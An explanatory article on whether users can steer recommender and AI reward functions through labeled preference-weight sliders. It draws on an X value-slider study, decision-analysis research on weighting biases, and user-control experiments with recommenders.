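# Can end users meaningfully steer an AI's reward by editing interpretable dials?

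## What does it mean to give users a dial on an AI's reward?

A reward dial is a labeled control that lets a user change how much a named quality counts in what an AI system optimizes. For example, in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) gave users of the social network X a slider marked "Caring". It is one of nineteen sliders, one for each value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The slider runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and starts at 0. A language model, GPT-4o, has already scored every post waiting in the user's feed from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses caring.

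When the user pushes the slider to the right, the software multiplies each post's mark by the new setting and sorts the feed again. A post about nursing a sick parent rises above posts with no caring in them. If the user pushes the slider left of zero, the same post sinks to the bottom. With all nineteen sliders at zero, every post ties, and the software keeps X's own order.

X's own order comes from a recommender system, software that selects and orders items, such as films or posts, for each user. Large recommenders mostly use engagement ranking, which orders items by predicted clicks, likes, replies or viewing time.

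### Reward, policy and weight

A reward function is a rule for scoring outcomes or behavior, and designers build or train a system to maximize that score. In the re-ranked feed, the marks and the slider settings together make up that rule. The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and it determines the behavior a user experiences, even if a dial sets the reward. The feed's policy is almost trivial (sort by score, show the top twenty), so a change in the reward shows up at once. In a robot or a chatbot, the policy is usually a neural network produced by long training, and the link between reward and behavior is much looser.

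Most dials act on a weighted sum:

score = w1 × v1 + w2 × v2 + ...

Each v is the amount of some quality in the item, and each w is a preference weight, which the user sets with a dial. Suppose a feed holds two posts. In one, a neighbor organizes meals for a sick friend, and the model scores it 5 for caring and 1 for achievement. In the other, a colleague announces a promotion, and the model scores it 1 for caring and 4 for achievement. The user leaves the achievement weight at 0.5 and moves only the caring dial.

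| Caring weight | Score of the meals post | Score of the promotion post | Post on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.5 | 1.0 | Promotion |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | Promotion |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Meals |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.0 | Meals |

One notch, from 0.25 to 0.5, reverses the order. Pushing on to 1 raises both scores and changes nothing that the user can see.

This formula is common in industry. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) give it in *CTRL-Rec* as the general form of modern recommender scoring, where each v is typically the predicted probability of a user action, such as liking an item or commenting on it. X published details of its own version in August 2026. In *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, Hutchinson (2026) relays a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, in which a like counts about 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and a share by copied link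 20. If those numbers multiply probabilities, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a copied link earns 0.05 for the like and 0.20 for the link.

Weights can also be negative. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a ranker that adds predictions of immediate engagement to predictions of later "downstream rewards", and subtracts for outcomes the company wants to avoid. Its engineers tune the weights outside the prediction model, so they can change them without retraining it. That separation also makes a user dial technically easy to add, since the software only has to look up a different number for each person.

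Platforms mostly don't share those numbers with users. They choose them through A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of users. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), which concerns Pinterest, notes that many systems apply one set of weights to every request for long periods. It proposes a program that learns to choose weights for each request, which personalizes them without asking the user.

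Whether a dial improves on this depends on alignment, the fit between what a system does and what the people it serves or affects want on reflection. People's behavior can differ from what they want on reflection. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who would like to see thoughtful long-form history videos but has not usually watched them. Engagement ranking uses revealed preferences, which it infers from behavior, while a dial collects stated preferences. Either can miss what the person would want after thinking it over. Alignment also covers people who never touch the settings, because a feed or a robot can affect them too.

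### Four things a dial can change

Two sliders that look identical on a screen can change different parts of a system. The simplest kind changes only the weights in a ranking score, as the Caring slider does. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a cruder version, a switch between ranking on personal taste alone and a mix of 60% genre-diverse and 40% personalized items. Controls like these take effect the next time the system sorts the items, and the user can undo the change just as quickly.

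A dial can instead feed its number to a model that engineers have trained to follow it. In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) had a robot arm trace a heart or a house with a paintbrush while a person adjusted two sliders, one for the brush's height and one for its angle. They trained the arm by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward. During training, the software repeatedly picked random slider settings and passed them to the policy along with the arm's position. A second network predicted the settings from the arm's behavior. The closer the prediction, the more reward the arm received, provided the arm also kept moving toward the next point of the outline. The resulting policy covers the whole range of settings, so a user can change them mid-stroke without anyone retraining it.

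Strictly speaking, the painting sliders set targets for behavior rather than weighing one quality against another. Engineers can train a model to follow preference weights in much the same way, and some language models work like this. In both cases, the model learns to follow the settings, but does so imperfectly. When Sheidlower and colleagues tried their method on a simulated two-legged walker, the walker avoided crashing about 94% of the time across many settings. They warn that two directly conflicting sliders may produce behavior the user did not expect.

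A dial on the reward that engineers use to train or retrain the system acts more slowly. *Once Generated, Ranked* (2026) describes such a reward, with numbers set by developers. It trains a recommender to compose whole sets of items, with a fixed weight of −0.15 for an item the user skips at once and −0.25 for a dislike. Doubling the penalty for dislikes would take effect only after another round of training, and then for everyone who shares the model. Sheidlower and colleagues see the same drawback in methods for teaching robots through human feedback, which often need long teaching sessions and then retraining whenever a preference changes.

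Other controls don't change any reward. A chatbot's personality setting may only add a sentence to the model's instructions. Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a direction to its internal activity while it runs. *Weight Coding* (2026) reports something comparable for a recommender of Pinterest posts. Engineers directly edited the recommender's internal parameters, which are also called weights but are not preference weights. A single number sets the strength of the edit. In offline tests, raising it from −1 to 5 increased the share of fresh items in the top ten from 2% to 70%, and the share never fell along the way. At high strength, a matching edit for shopping products also concentrated the results.

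So a control can be powerful without changing a reward, but it has no stated objective. Nobody can tell from the number 5 what the recommendations will now lose in exchange for freshness, or how the edit combines with the reward used to train the model.

A control of this sort is not really a reward dial, yet many products sold as control over "the algorithm" either work this way or come from companies that do not disclose what the setting changes. A topic list like the one described in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) could control a ranking weight, a filter or a line of instructions, and the screen would look the same. A reward dial can also look like something else. Carroll and colleagues built a text box in which people type requests such as "Never recommend me war movies". It resembles a chatbot prompt, but the software estimates how well each film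 fits the request, multiplies that estimate by a preference weight and adds the result to the engagement score. The platform would normally fix that weight, though the researchers note that a user could set it.

### Five tests of meaningful steering

A control can change a system a great deal and still not serve its user. Steering is meaningful to the extent that it passes five tests, and the Caring slider experiment bears on all of them.

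1. The user can predict what a setting does. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues renamed several of Schwartz's values for lay readers ("Face" became "Reputation") and put a definition beside each slider. They still count prediction as an open problem, because several sliders at once can pull a feed in conflicting directions.

2. The user can express a preference with it. Of the 47 people who could move all nineteen sliders, 93.6% chose settings that correlated positively with their answers to a standard questionnaire on personal values. The average correlation was a modest 0.39. Some wishes do not fit on sliders at all, such as wanting more caring in political posts only.

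3. The system obeys, meaning that its behavior changes in the direction of the setting and by about the right amount. This depends on the available material as well as on the software. The re-ranked feeds in the final comparison drew on roughly 210 posts that X had already selected. If none of them expressed achievement, no setting could bring achievement to the top.

4. The user can recognize the result. The researchers showed people two unlabeled feeds, one ordered by their own settings and one by X, and asked which was which. Guessing would score 50%. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and people who had moved more than one, 61.5%. Satisfaction is no substitute for this test, because a placebo control satisfies users although it does nothing.

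5. The user still endorses the setting later, without unacceptable side effects, a side effect being a change in something the user did not ask to change. Each participant used the sliders in a single session, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their settings for a month. One side effect did appear. On average the new feeds expressed all nineteen values more strongly than X's order had, because the re-ranking favored value-laden posts in general.

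A system can pass one test and fail another. It may follow a setting exactly even though the setting never expressed what the user wanted. In this case, called misconfiguration, the system pursues something the user did not intend, and the more closely it follows the setting, the further it gets from what the user wanted.

### The case for dials and the case against

The case for dials begins with people wanting different things. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people wanted unreliable news removed from their feeds entirely, while others wanted to see it so that they could discuss it with friends and family who had also seen it. No single central rule can satisfy both groups. The engagement ranking that a dial would replace is not neutral either, since pleasure and novelty were the values expressed most strongly in participants' ordinary X feeds. Users can also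 see a dial's setting and question it. For example, anyone who knows that X counts a copied link forty times as heavily as a like can ask why and argue for another number. Users without a dial rely on their own theories of how the algorithm works, and some click "like" on posts they do not care about in the hope of crowding out the ones they dislike.

The case against giving users a dial is that they can make mistakes with it, that it gives them more work, and that it lets companies blame them for the results. Users have to predict how a number will affect behavior. This takes a little arithmetic with two posts and two weights, but nobody can do it in their head with two hundred posts and nineteen weights. Choosing the settings is also work. Some participants with all nineteen sliders complained of too many options, although that group's average effort rating did not differ significantly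 from that of people who could move only a few. Values also change with life events, so someone has to readjust the settings. Once a user has touched a slider, a company can describe a harmful feed as the user's own choice, even though the company decided which qualities got a slider, how to score them, and which posts were considered for the feed.

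## Why can a preference weight mislead the person who sets it?

Someone who gives calmness 75% of the weight and relevance 25% probably means that calmness matters three times as much. But in a weighted sum, the weights only multiply each post's scores. Whether calmer posts rise in the ranking depends on how much the available posts differ in calmness, which the slider doesn't show, on which combinations of qualities those posts have, and on whether another slider already covers nearly the same quality.

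A preference weight can mislead the person who sets it even when the scores are accurate and the system applies the weight exactly. Decision analysts, who help people choose by scoring options on several qualities, have studied this problem since the 1970s.

### Weights multiply differences

Suppose post P scores 0.8 for relevance and 0.5 for calmness, and post Q scores 0.2 for relevance and 0.6 for calmness.

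| Share of the weight on calmness | Score of P | Score of Q | Post on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.40 | P |
| 75% | 0.575 | 0.50 | P |
| 95% | 0.515 | 0.58 | Q |

P leads by 0.6 on relevance, and Q leads by 0.1 on calmness. If c is the share of weight on calmness and the rest is on relevance, Q wins when 0.1 × c is larger than 0.6 × (1 − c), which means c is above 6/7, or about 86%. The user can therefore move the slider through most of its range without changing which one wins.

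Whether that is a mistake depends on what the user meant, which the slider doesn't show. If calmness matters more to them across the whole range of posts, from the most frantic they can imagine to the most peaceful, then P should stay on top, because P and Q are almost equally calm. But if they wanted the calmer of these two posts, even if it was much less relevant, 75% was the wrong setting.

Engineers can make a dial more responsive by rescaling each measure so that the worst available post gets 0 and the best gets 1. Q then wins as soon as calmness has more than half the weight. But the meaning of a setting now depends on the batch of posts. With calmness at 60%, Q beats P by 0.6 to 0.4. If a frantic post with relevance 0.5 and calmness 0 is added, it widens the calmness scale and raises P's calmness score from 0 to 0.83. P then beats Q by 0.90 to 0.60, although the slider hasn't moved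 and the frantic post comes last.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, describes a car purchase in which stretching each scale to fit the available cars leads to an absurd choice. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. On each criterion, the worst of the three scores 0 and the best scores 10. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, gets 10 for price and wins with 7.0 points. The most expensive, an Accord, gets 0 for price and 10 for everything else, for a total of 3.0 (the paper prints 0.3, evidently a slip). The buyer therefore saves $200 but gets a car with worse fuel economy, performance and style than the Accord.

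### People neglect the range

In theory, the buyer should have cut the weight on price after seeing how little the prices differed, because on stretched scales a weight has to shrink in proportion to the range it covers. Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. On an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none, the average in their experiments was 0.34, according to Monat's summary of the literature.

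How much people adjust their weights to the range of each quality depends a good deal on how they are asked. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments comparing three methods. When people rated how important each quality was, as they do with most sliders, the range sensitivity index was 0.12. It rose to 0.62 when they compared specific improvements, and to between 0.63 and 0.78 when they stated how much of one quality they would give up for another.

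Other experiments that Monat reviews support the same conclusion. In a 1976 study, college students judged other students from midterm and final grades, and the weight they gave each exam did not change with the reported range of scores. Beattie and Baron found no effect of range on the weights in five of their six experiments. The exception used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which the participants could not connect to anything they knew.

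That exception suggests that people normally bring their own sense of scale. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, also suspected that people have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the available options change. This makes range neglect look less foolish, because a person who says that price matters a lot is thinking of car prices in general. The error comes from applying that answer to a $200 difference.

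Monat therefore proposes keeping the importance weights but using fixed scales. The decision-maker chooses the ends of each scale from experience, for instance $4,000 and $6,000 for a large television, so that a small difference in price makes only a small difference in score. The 0-to-6 marks behind the Caring slider come close to this, since a post's mark does not depend on the other posts in the batch. A fixed scale gives the setting a stable meaning, but the dial will have little effect on days when the posts' marks hardly differ.

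### Asking about the swing

The standard remedy is swing weighting, which includes each quality's range in the question the user answers. For P and Q, the user imagines a post with the worse score on each quality, so relevance 0.2 and calmness 0.5. They may make one of two improvements, called swings, by raising either relevance to 0.8 or calmness to 0.6. The user says which swing they would rather have and how much the other is worth by comparison.

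Say a user values the relevance swing at 100 points and the calmness swing at 50. To turn these into slider settings, the software divides each by the size of its swing. Relevance gets 100 / 0.6, or about 167, and calmness gets 50 / 0.1, or 500. Calmness therefore gets 75% of the total weight (500 out of 667).

| Value of the calmness swing, if the relevance swing is worth 100 | Share of the weight on calmness | Result |
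|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | P wins |
| 100 | 86% | Tie |
| 200 | 92% | Q wins |

So the setting that seemed to mean "calmness matters three times as much" actually fits someone who values the available gain in calmness half as much as the available gain in relevance. The converted weights also apply to tomorrow's posts, provided that an extra 0.1 of calmness is worth the same everywhere on the scale.

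Swing weighting reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Monat recalculates the car buyer's weights for someone who adjusts about as well as people did with swing weighting in Fischer's experiments. The weight on price falls from 0.7 to 0.507, when it should fall to 0.179. With those weights the Cavalier still scores higher than the Accord, 5.07 to 4.94. To use the method, users also need to know what a step from 0.5 to 0.6 in calmness looks like, which in practice means showing them posts.

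### Compromises that no setting reaches

Better questions can't help when the formula rules out what the user wants. Suppose an assistant picks one film for the evening, and the user has a slider between informative and funny. A documentary scores 1 for informative and 0 for funny, a comedy scores 0 and 1, and a travel show scores 0.4 on both.

If w is the weight on informative, the documentary scores w, the comedy scores 1 − w, and the travel show scores 0.4 at every setting. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the travel show never wins. The assistant plays the comedy at 0.49 and the documentary at 0.51, so a user who moves the slider to the middle to get a bit of both still gets one or the other. If the travel show scored 0.6 on both qualities, it would win at every setting between 0.4 and 0.6.

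It is rational to want the weaker travel show. It is Pareto optimal, meaning no other option is better in one quality without being worse in the other. Together, such options form the Pareto front. On a graph of the two qualities, a straight line from the documentary to the comedy passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the travel show lies below it at (0.4, 0.4). A weighted sum can only pick options where the front bulges outward, so it can't pick the travel show. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why weighted sums miss the other options on the front.

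In the 1970s, Denver wanted a police handgun bullet that would reliably stop an attacker while causing as little serious injury as possible. Experts rated 80 bullets on both counts. Eight were on the Pareto front, according to Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). But McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, calculated that only three could have the highest weighted sum. The least injurious bullet wins if the weight on stopping power is below 0.33, the most powerful wins if it is above 0.54, and a compromise wins in between. A dial for this decision would look continuous but offer only three choices.

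The same limit applies when engineers train AI systems on several rewards. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes this point about language models trained with fixed weights, and proposes changing the weights during training to reach more of the front. Another option is to replace the sum. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a test bed for policies that follow preference settings, got its most robust results on awkwardly shaped fronts from a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scoring, which judges an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. With an ideal of 1 on both qualities and equal weights, the documentary and the comedy each have a shortfall of 0.5, and the weaker travel show's is 0.3. The travel show now wins at any setting from 0.375 to 0.625. But someone has to supply the ideal, and in *GraphAllocBench* the software could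 only estimate it as training progressed.

Users may also not expect that, in a sum, enough of one quality makes up for any lack of another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to this where safety, legality or privacy is at stake, because a gain in helpfulness can then offset a violation. It recommends taking such requirements out of the sum and enforcing them separately. A parent who never wants violent films on the family account needs a filter, because whatever finite penalty they put on violence, a good enough film could outweigh it.

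Unreachable compromises are less of a problem for feeds than for systems that have to pick one thing. Someone who watches the documentary one night and the comedy the next gets an average of 0.5 on each quality, which is better than watching the weaker travel show twice. But if the three films appear as a ranked list, the travel show comes last whenever the slider is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is where someone looking for a compromise would set it.

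Even the compromises that a weight can reach may be unevenly spaced, so that equal changes in the weight produce unequal changes in the outcome. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, trained a small language model to summarize Reddit posts at evenly spaced weights, with one reward for quality and another for factual faithfulness. The largest change in the two scores from one setting to the next was 5.9 times the smallest. In a simple treasure-hunting game that trades the value of the treasure against travel time, the ratio was 17. *SURF* estimates how fast the outcome changes at each weight and spaces the settings accordingly. This cut the ratio to 2.9 for the summaries, though that estimate was noisy, and to 1.45 for the game. A dial could be relabeled in the same way so that equal turns would produce roughly equal changes in the scores, though users might not notice them as equal.

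### Two dials for one quality

Overlapping dials cause another problem. Suppose a news analysis scores 0.9 for informative and 0.4 for calm, while a garden video scores 0.4 for informative and 0.8 for calm. With both sliders at 1, the analysis wins by 1.3 to 1.2. The company then adds a "gentle" slider, but the scoring model gives nearly every post the same score for gentle as for calm. When a user who likes gentle posts sets the new slider to 1 as well, the garden video wins by 2.0 to 1.7.

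The user's taste hasn't changed, but calmness now counts twice, so its share of the total weight has risen from half to two thirds. Setting calm and gentle to 0.5 each would restore the old order, but only someone who knows that the scores overlap would think of it. Dials for opposite qualities cancel out. If every post's score for exciting is 1 minus its score for calm, setting both sliders to full strength adds exactly 1 to every post's total and leaves the order unchanged. The nineteen value sliders from the X experiment could have both problems, since Schwartz's theory arranges the values in a circle, with related ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. In language models, even dials with unrelated names may overlap, because training for one quality can shift others.

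This effect is a matter of arithmetic and would occur even for a user with perfect judgment. Psychologists have found a similar effect in how people assign weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) presented the same three objectives as three, four, five or six attributes and asked people to weight them. People gave significantly more total weight to objectives that were divided into more parts. This splitting bias appeared with several ways of asking for weights, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options.

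*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) explains splitting bias by supposing that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. If a user wants calmness and information to count equally, equal shares are right when each has one slider. If the company splits calmness into two sliders, equal shares give it 67% of the weight, and a user who corrects half of the error still leaves it at 58%. The company therefore influences the result before anyone touches the sliders, by deciding how many each topic gets.

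How strongly this affects any one person is less certain. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that averages over large groups drift toward even weights anyway and don't describe individuals. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports a later experiment in which splitting an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. It proposes a simpler cause, that people mostly use the numbers to express the order of their priorities and only partly to express their strength. If so, a user who types 70 and 30 may be telling the system little beyond which of the two matters more.

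### Preferences that depend on the question

A large body of psychological research suggests that people often work out what they prefer while answering. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people give opposite answers to two questions that should get the same one. Range neglect and the splitting bias, by contrast, suggest that people already have the right weights but report them badly.

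Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of these experiments in a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other one. People apparently focus more on the amounts of money when they name a price and more on the odds when they choose.

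The effect also appears outside gambling. In a problem about highway safety, 67% of people chose a program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programs equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would prefer the program that saved more lives. Setting a slider is more like filling in that number than choosing between programs. So it is quite possible that someone would pick Q when they see both posts but set weights that rank P first. This is an inference, since the experiments did not involve sliders on a feed.

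There is some direct evidence from recommenders, however. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska, in *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2024), had 121 people use different controls to tune film recommendations for relevance, diversity and novelty. People with sliders put an average of 51% of the weight on relevance, while those who distributed virtual coins with plus and minus buttons put 42% on it. The researchers found no substantial difference in the starting weights that could explain this gap. They also observe that the number has no inherent meaning to users, unlike a price limit in a shop, so they can judge it only against the other numbers or their previous setting.

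Economists spent years trying to eliminate these reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' findings, with real incentives and economists running the sessions, but the reversals still occurred. They disappeared in later market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A feed provides plenty of repetition, but the feedback is weak and users face no obvious penalty for inconsistency.

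### When rough weights are good enough

In many cases the exact weights make no difference, and then all of this matters little. Dawes compared human judges with formulas that add up the same information. In one version, a computer drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem and fixed only their signs, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favor. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome. The regression weights, which statisticians fit to past cases, were tested on new ones.

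| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat the fitted weights in three of the four rows. Random weights did at least as well as the judges. This is because different weighted sums of the same scores tend to agree. If two qualities are unrelated, a total that doubles the weight on one correlates 0.80 with a total that doubles the weight on the other. A user who sets the weights only roughly may therefore lose very little.

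This comfort holds only if someone has picked the right qualities and knows in which direction each one counts, and if more of a quality is always better. A user who wants some political posts but not a feed full of them can't express that with a single weight. The scores also have to be on comparable scales. Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to add up test scores and grade averages with equal weights without first standardizing them, meaning rescaling them to the same spread. Equal sliders for P and Q have this problem, since relevance varies six times as much as calmness. And in a system that adds up its reward over time, a small weight on something frequent can affect the total more than a large weight on something rare.

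The remaining condition is that the qualities do not trade off against each other, and McClelland argued that in real decisions they nearly always do. A model that predicts grades scores everyone, including students who are strong or weak on every measure, and any sensible weights will rate those students similarly. But a person making a choice compares only the options left after the clearly worse ones have dropped out, and among these, more of one quality means less of another. In one of McClelland's examples with moderate trade-offs, someone's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and equal weights explain only about 12% of the variation in how that person would rate the remaining options.

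The loss from a poor final choice is often smaller. In the same example, equal weights lead to an option worth 90% as much to that person as the best one available. Any weight from 0.1 to 0.4 on the less important quality leads to an option worth at least 95% as much as the best. Reversing the two weights loses 40% of the best option's value.

When Denver officials choosing a police bullet could not agree on weights, the analysts used equal ones. Dawes considers this a success because the chosen bullet stopped attackers better and injured people less than the one then in use. McClelland calculates that the same choice would give someone who put 0.7 of the weight on stopping power only 65% of the value of their own best choice. Both are right, because rough weights found an improvement that everyone could accept but were a poor guide to which of the best options a particular person would prefer.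 A personal dial is meant to reflect that person's preference.

As a low-effort compromise, McClelland suggests asking people only to rank their priorities, then deriving the weights from that order. The Automobile Club of Southern California scored 24 cars on 11 qualities with carefully chosen weights. Equal weights selected a car that scored 13% lower by the club's own standard, while weights based on rank alone selected the same car as the club's weights. But people have to rank the swings rather than the qualities in general. If a user ranks calmness above relevance in general, and the software turns this into weights of 67% and 33% on the raw scores, P still beats Q by 0.60 to 0.47.

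## Can people shape recommendations by setting weights?

People who get working weight sliders usually like them, and many can pick out the recommendations that their own settings produced. The evidence that people like the sliders is older and more plentiful. In most experiments, people rated the recommendations and their own satisfaction knowing that they had just adjusted the system.

### Liking the sliders and liking the results

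Harper, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, added two dials to a film recommender, one for how popular the films should be and one for how recent. People with the dials rated the resulting recommendations more highly. Their chosen settings also varied from person to person, which is a reason to let each person choose.

Other early experiments found a gap between how people felt about a system and how they rated what it recommended. In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (2012), Knijnenburg, Bostandjiev and colleagues gave 267 Facebook users a program that suggests bands their friends like. The program gives each friend a starting weight based on how much their taste overlaps with the user's, then scores each band by adding up the weights of the friends who like it. Some participants had sliders to change their friends' weights.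 Others had sliders to change the weights of bands they already liked, which changed the overlap and therefore the friends' weights. The rest had no sliders.

People with sliders found the program easier to understand, and people who understood it better felt more in control, thought more highly of the recommendations and were more satisfied. But average ratings of the individual bands hardly differed. They were 3.27 out of 5 without sliders, 3.38 with sliders for friends and 3.15 with sliders for bands. The program considered at most ten bands and ten friends per person, which also limited what the sliders could change.

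Parra and Brusilovsky found an even wider gap between how much people liked the controls and how much the controls improved ratings in *User-controllable Personalization* (2015). They asked forty people, mostly researchers or doctoral students, to choose interesting papers from a conference program, once from a fixed list and once with SetFusion, a tool with three sliders. The sliders weight a paper's popularity with attendees, its similarity to papers the user has already chosen, and how often other researchers have cited its authors. Thirty-six people preferred SetFusion, and the other four liked both versions. Yet the papers' average rating was 2.46 out of 5 with the sliders and 2.48 without them.

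One measure, average precision, did improve by 0.08. It is higher when relevant papers are near the top of the list. Parra and Brusilovsky warn that the comparison is uneven, because SetFusion let each person produce a series of lists, while the plain version gave them only one. SetFusion also includes a diagram that shows which method recommended each paper, so its popularity can't be attributed to the sliders alone.

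The sliders can still be useful despite these results. Sixty percent of the SetFusion participants said that the fixed list took more effort, and only 17.5% said that of the sliders. A tool that finds equally good papers with less effort is worth having. But satisfaction is weak evidence that a setting has made the recommendations fit the person better, since people can also be satisfied with a placebo setting that changes nothing.

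Ratings rose clearly in *How Do Different Levels of User Control Affect Cognitive Load* (Jin, Cardoso and Verbert, 2017). Ninety Spotify users tried three versions of a music recommender in varying order. The second version added a control to the first, and the third added another. The researchers ran the experiment with three recommendation methods, and the ranges below cover all three.

| What people could do | Average workload score (0–100) | Average song rating (1–5) |
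|---|---|---|
| Sort the list | 30–34 | 2.1–2.6 |
| Also choose the artists, songs or genres behind it | 39–46 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Also set weights | 50–57 | 3.3–3.5 |

The version with weights got the best ratings and took the most work. It is less clear how much the weights themselves added. Adding them raised the average rating by 0.5 to 0.6 points with two of the methods, but by only 0.06 with the third. When every control was available, the weights accounted for only 12% to 21% of interactions, while sorting and rating songs accounted for more than half.

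Jin and colleagues conclude that mainly people with experience of recommenders want to adjust weights. Their data give little support for this conclusion, because 91.1% of the participants who wanted such controls had that experience, but so did 86.7% of all participants.

A follow-up study, *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems* (Jin, Tintarev and Verbert, 2018), tested the controls separately and in combination. It divided 240 people into eight groups and gave each group a different set of controls. The most favorable single control was the simplest, which let people remove songs from the list and reorder it. The most beneficial combination let people choose the source material and set weights. Weights seem to be more useful when people can also decide what they are weighting.

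### A comparison without labels

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the nineteen value sliders for X more strictly, by not telling people which recommendations their settings had produced. They ran two experiments and fixed the main analysis in advance.

The ranking depends on how GPT-4o scores each post, from 0 to 6, on each of nineteen values. The model receives the post's text, images and link descriptions, the definitions of the values, and two sample posts that the researchers scored by hand. For example, a post by someone explaining how they rose to vice president at Amazon got 6 for achievement, 3 for power and 0 for caring. A user who set achievement to 1 and power to −1 would give it 6 − 3 = 3 points. If the user lowered achievement to 0.5, the post would get 0 points, the same as a post that expresses neither value.

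The researchers checked the model's marks against about 4,500 posts that at least four people had already scored. The model's mark differed from the average human mark by 0.95 points, while a typical person's mark differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model is therefore about as reliable as one human reader, but human readers disagree quite a lot, especially about caring, where the typical difference was 1.62 points. With a slider at 1, a one-point marking error moves a post as far as lowering the slider one notch moves a post marked 4.

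In the first experiment, 141 people in the United States installed a browser extension that collected posts from their X feeds. They also answered a standard 57-question survey about their values. The software took the four values that mattered most to each person, skipping any that did not appear in the collected posts. It ranked a fresh batch of about 270 posts by each value in turn, with a weight of 1 on that value and 0 on the rest. Participants saw the top twenty posts next to the top twenty in X's order, without labels and with the sides chosen at random. They judged which feed contained more content reflecting the value, which the screen named and defined. Anyone who got all four comparisons right earned an extra 50 cents.

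They chose correctly in 76.1% of 564 comparisons. That sounds like three quarters of the way to perfect, but a coin would get 50%. Suppose that people either recognize the right feed or guess, and that half of the guesses are right. If r is the share of comparisons in which they truly recognize it, then

share correct = r + (1 − r) / 2, so r = 2 × share correct − 1.

The second experiment let people set the sliders themselves, and the same formula applies to its results.

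| Who chose the setting | Correct | Truly recognized, if everyone else guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Software, one value | 76.1% | 52% |
| User, one slider moved | 72.6% | 45% |
| User, more than one slider moved | 61.5% | 23% |

Most people apparently recognize such a feed on some occasions and miss it on others, so the 52% in the last column is not the share of people who can see the difference. In the first experiment, 36.8% of participants got all four comparisons right. That is close to the 34% expected if everyone had the same 76.1% chance of being right each time. If 52% of participants had always recognized the feed and everyone else had guessed, about 55% would have got all four right.

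Some of the variation comes from differences between values. The table shows every value with at least thirty comparisons, plus the one with the lowest score.

| Value | Comparisons | Correct | Truly recognized, if everyone else guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% | 79% |
| Universal concern (equality and justice) | 55 | 89.1% | 78% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% | 73% |
| Societal security | 45 | 75.6% | 51% |
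| Self-directed thoughts | 84 | 72.6% | 45% |
| Personal security | 36 | 69.4% | 39% |
| Hedonism (pleasure) | 39 | 69.2% | 38% |
| Self-directed actions | 71 | 62.0% | 24% |
| Interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) | 17 | 47.1% | 0% |

The zero is less certain than it looks. With only 17 comparisons, the plausible range for interpersonal conformity runs from 24% to 71% correct.

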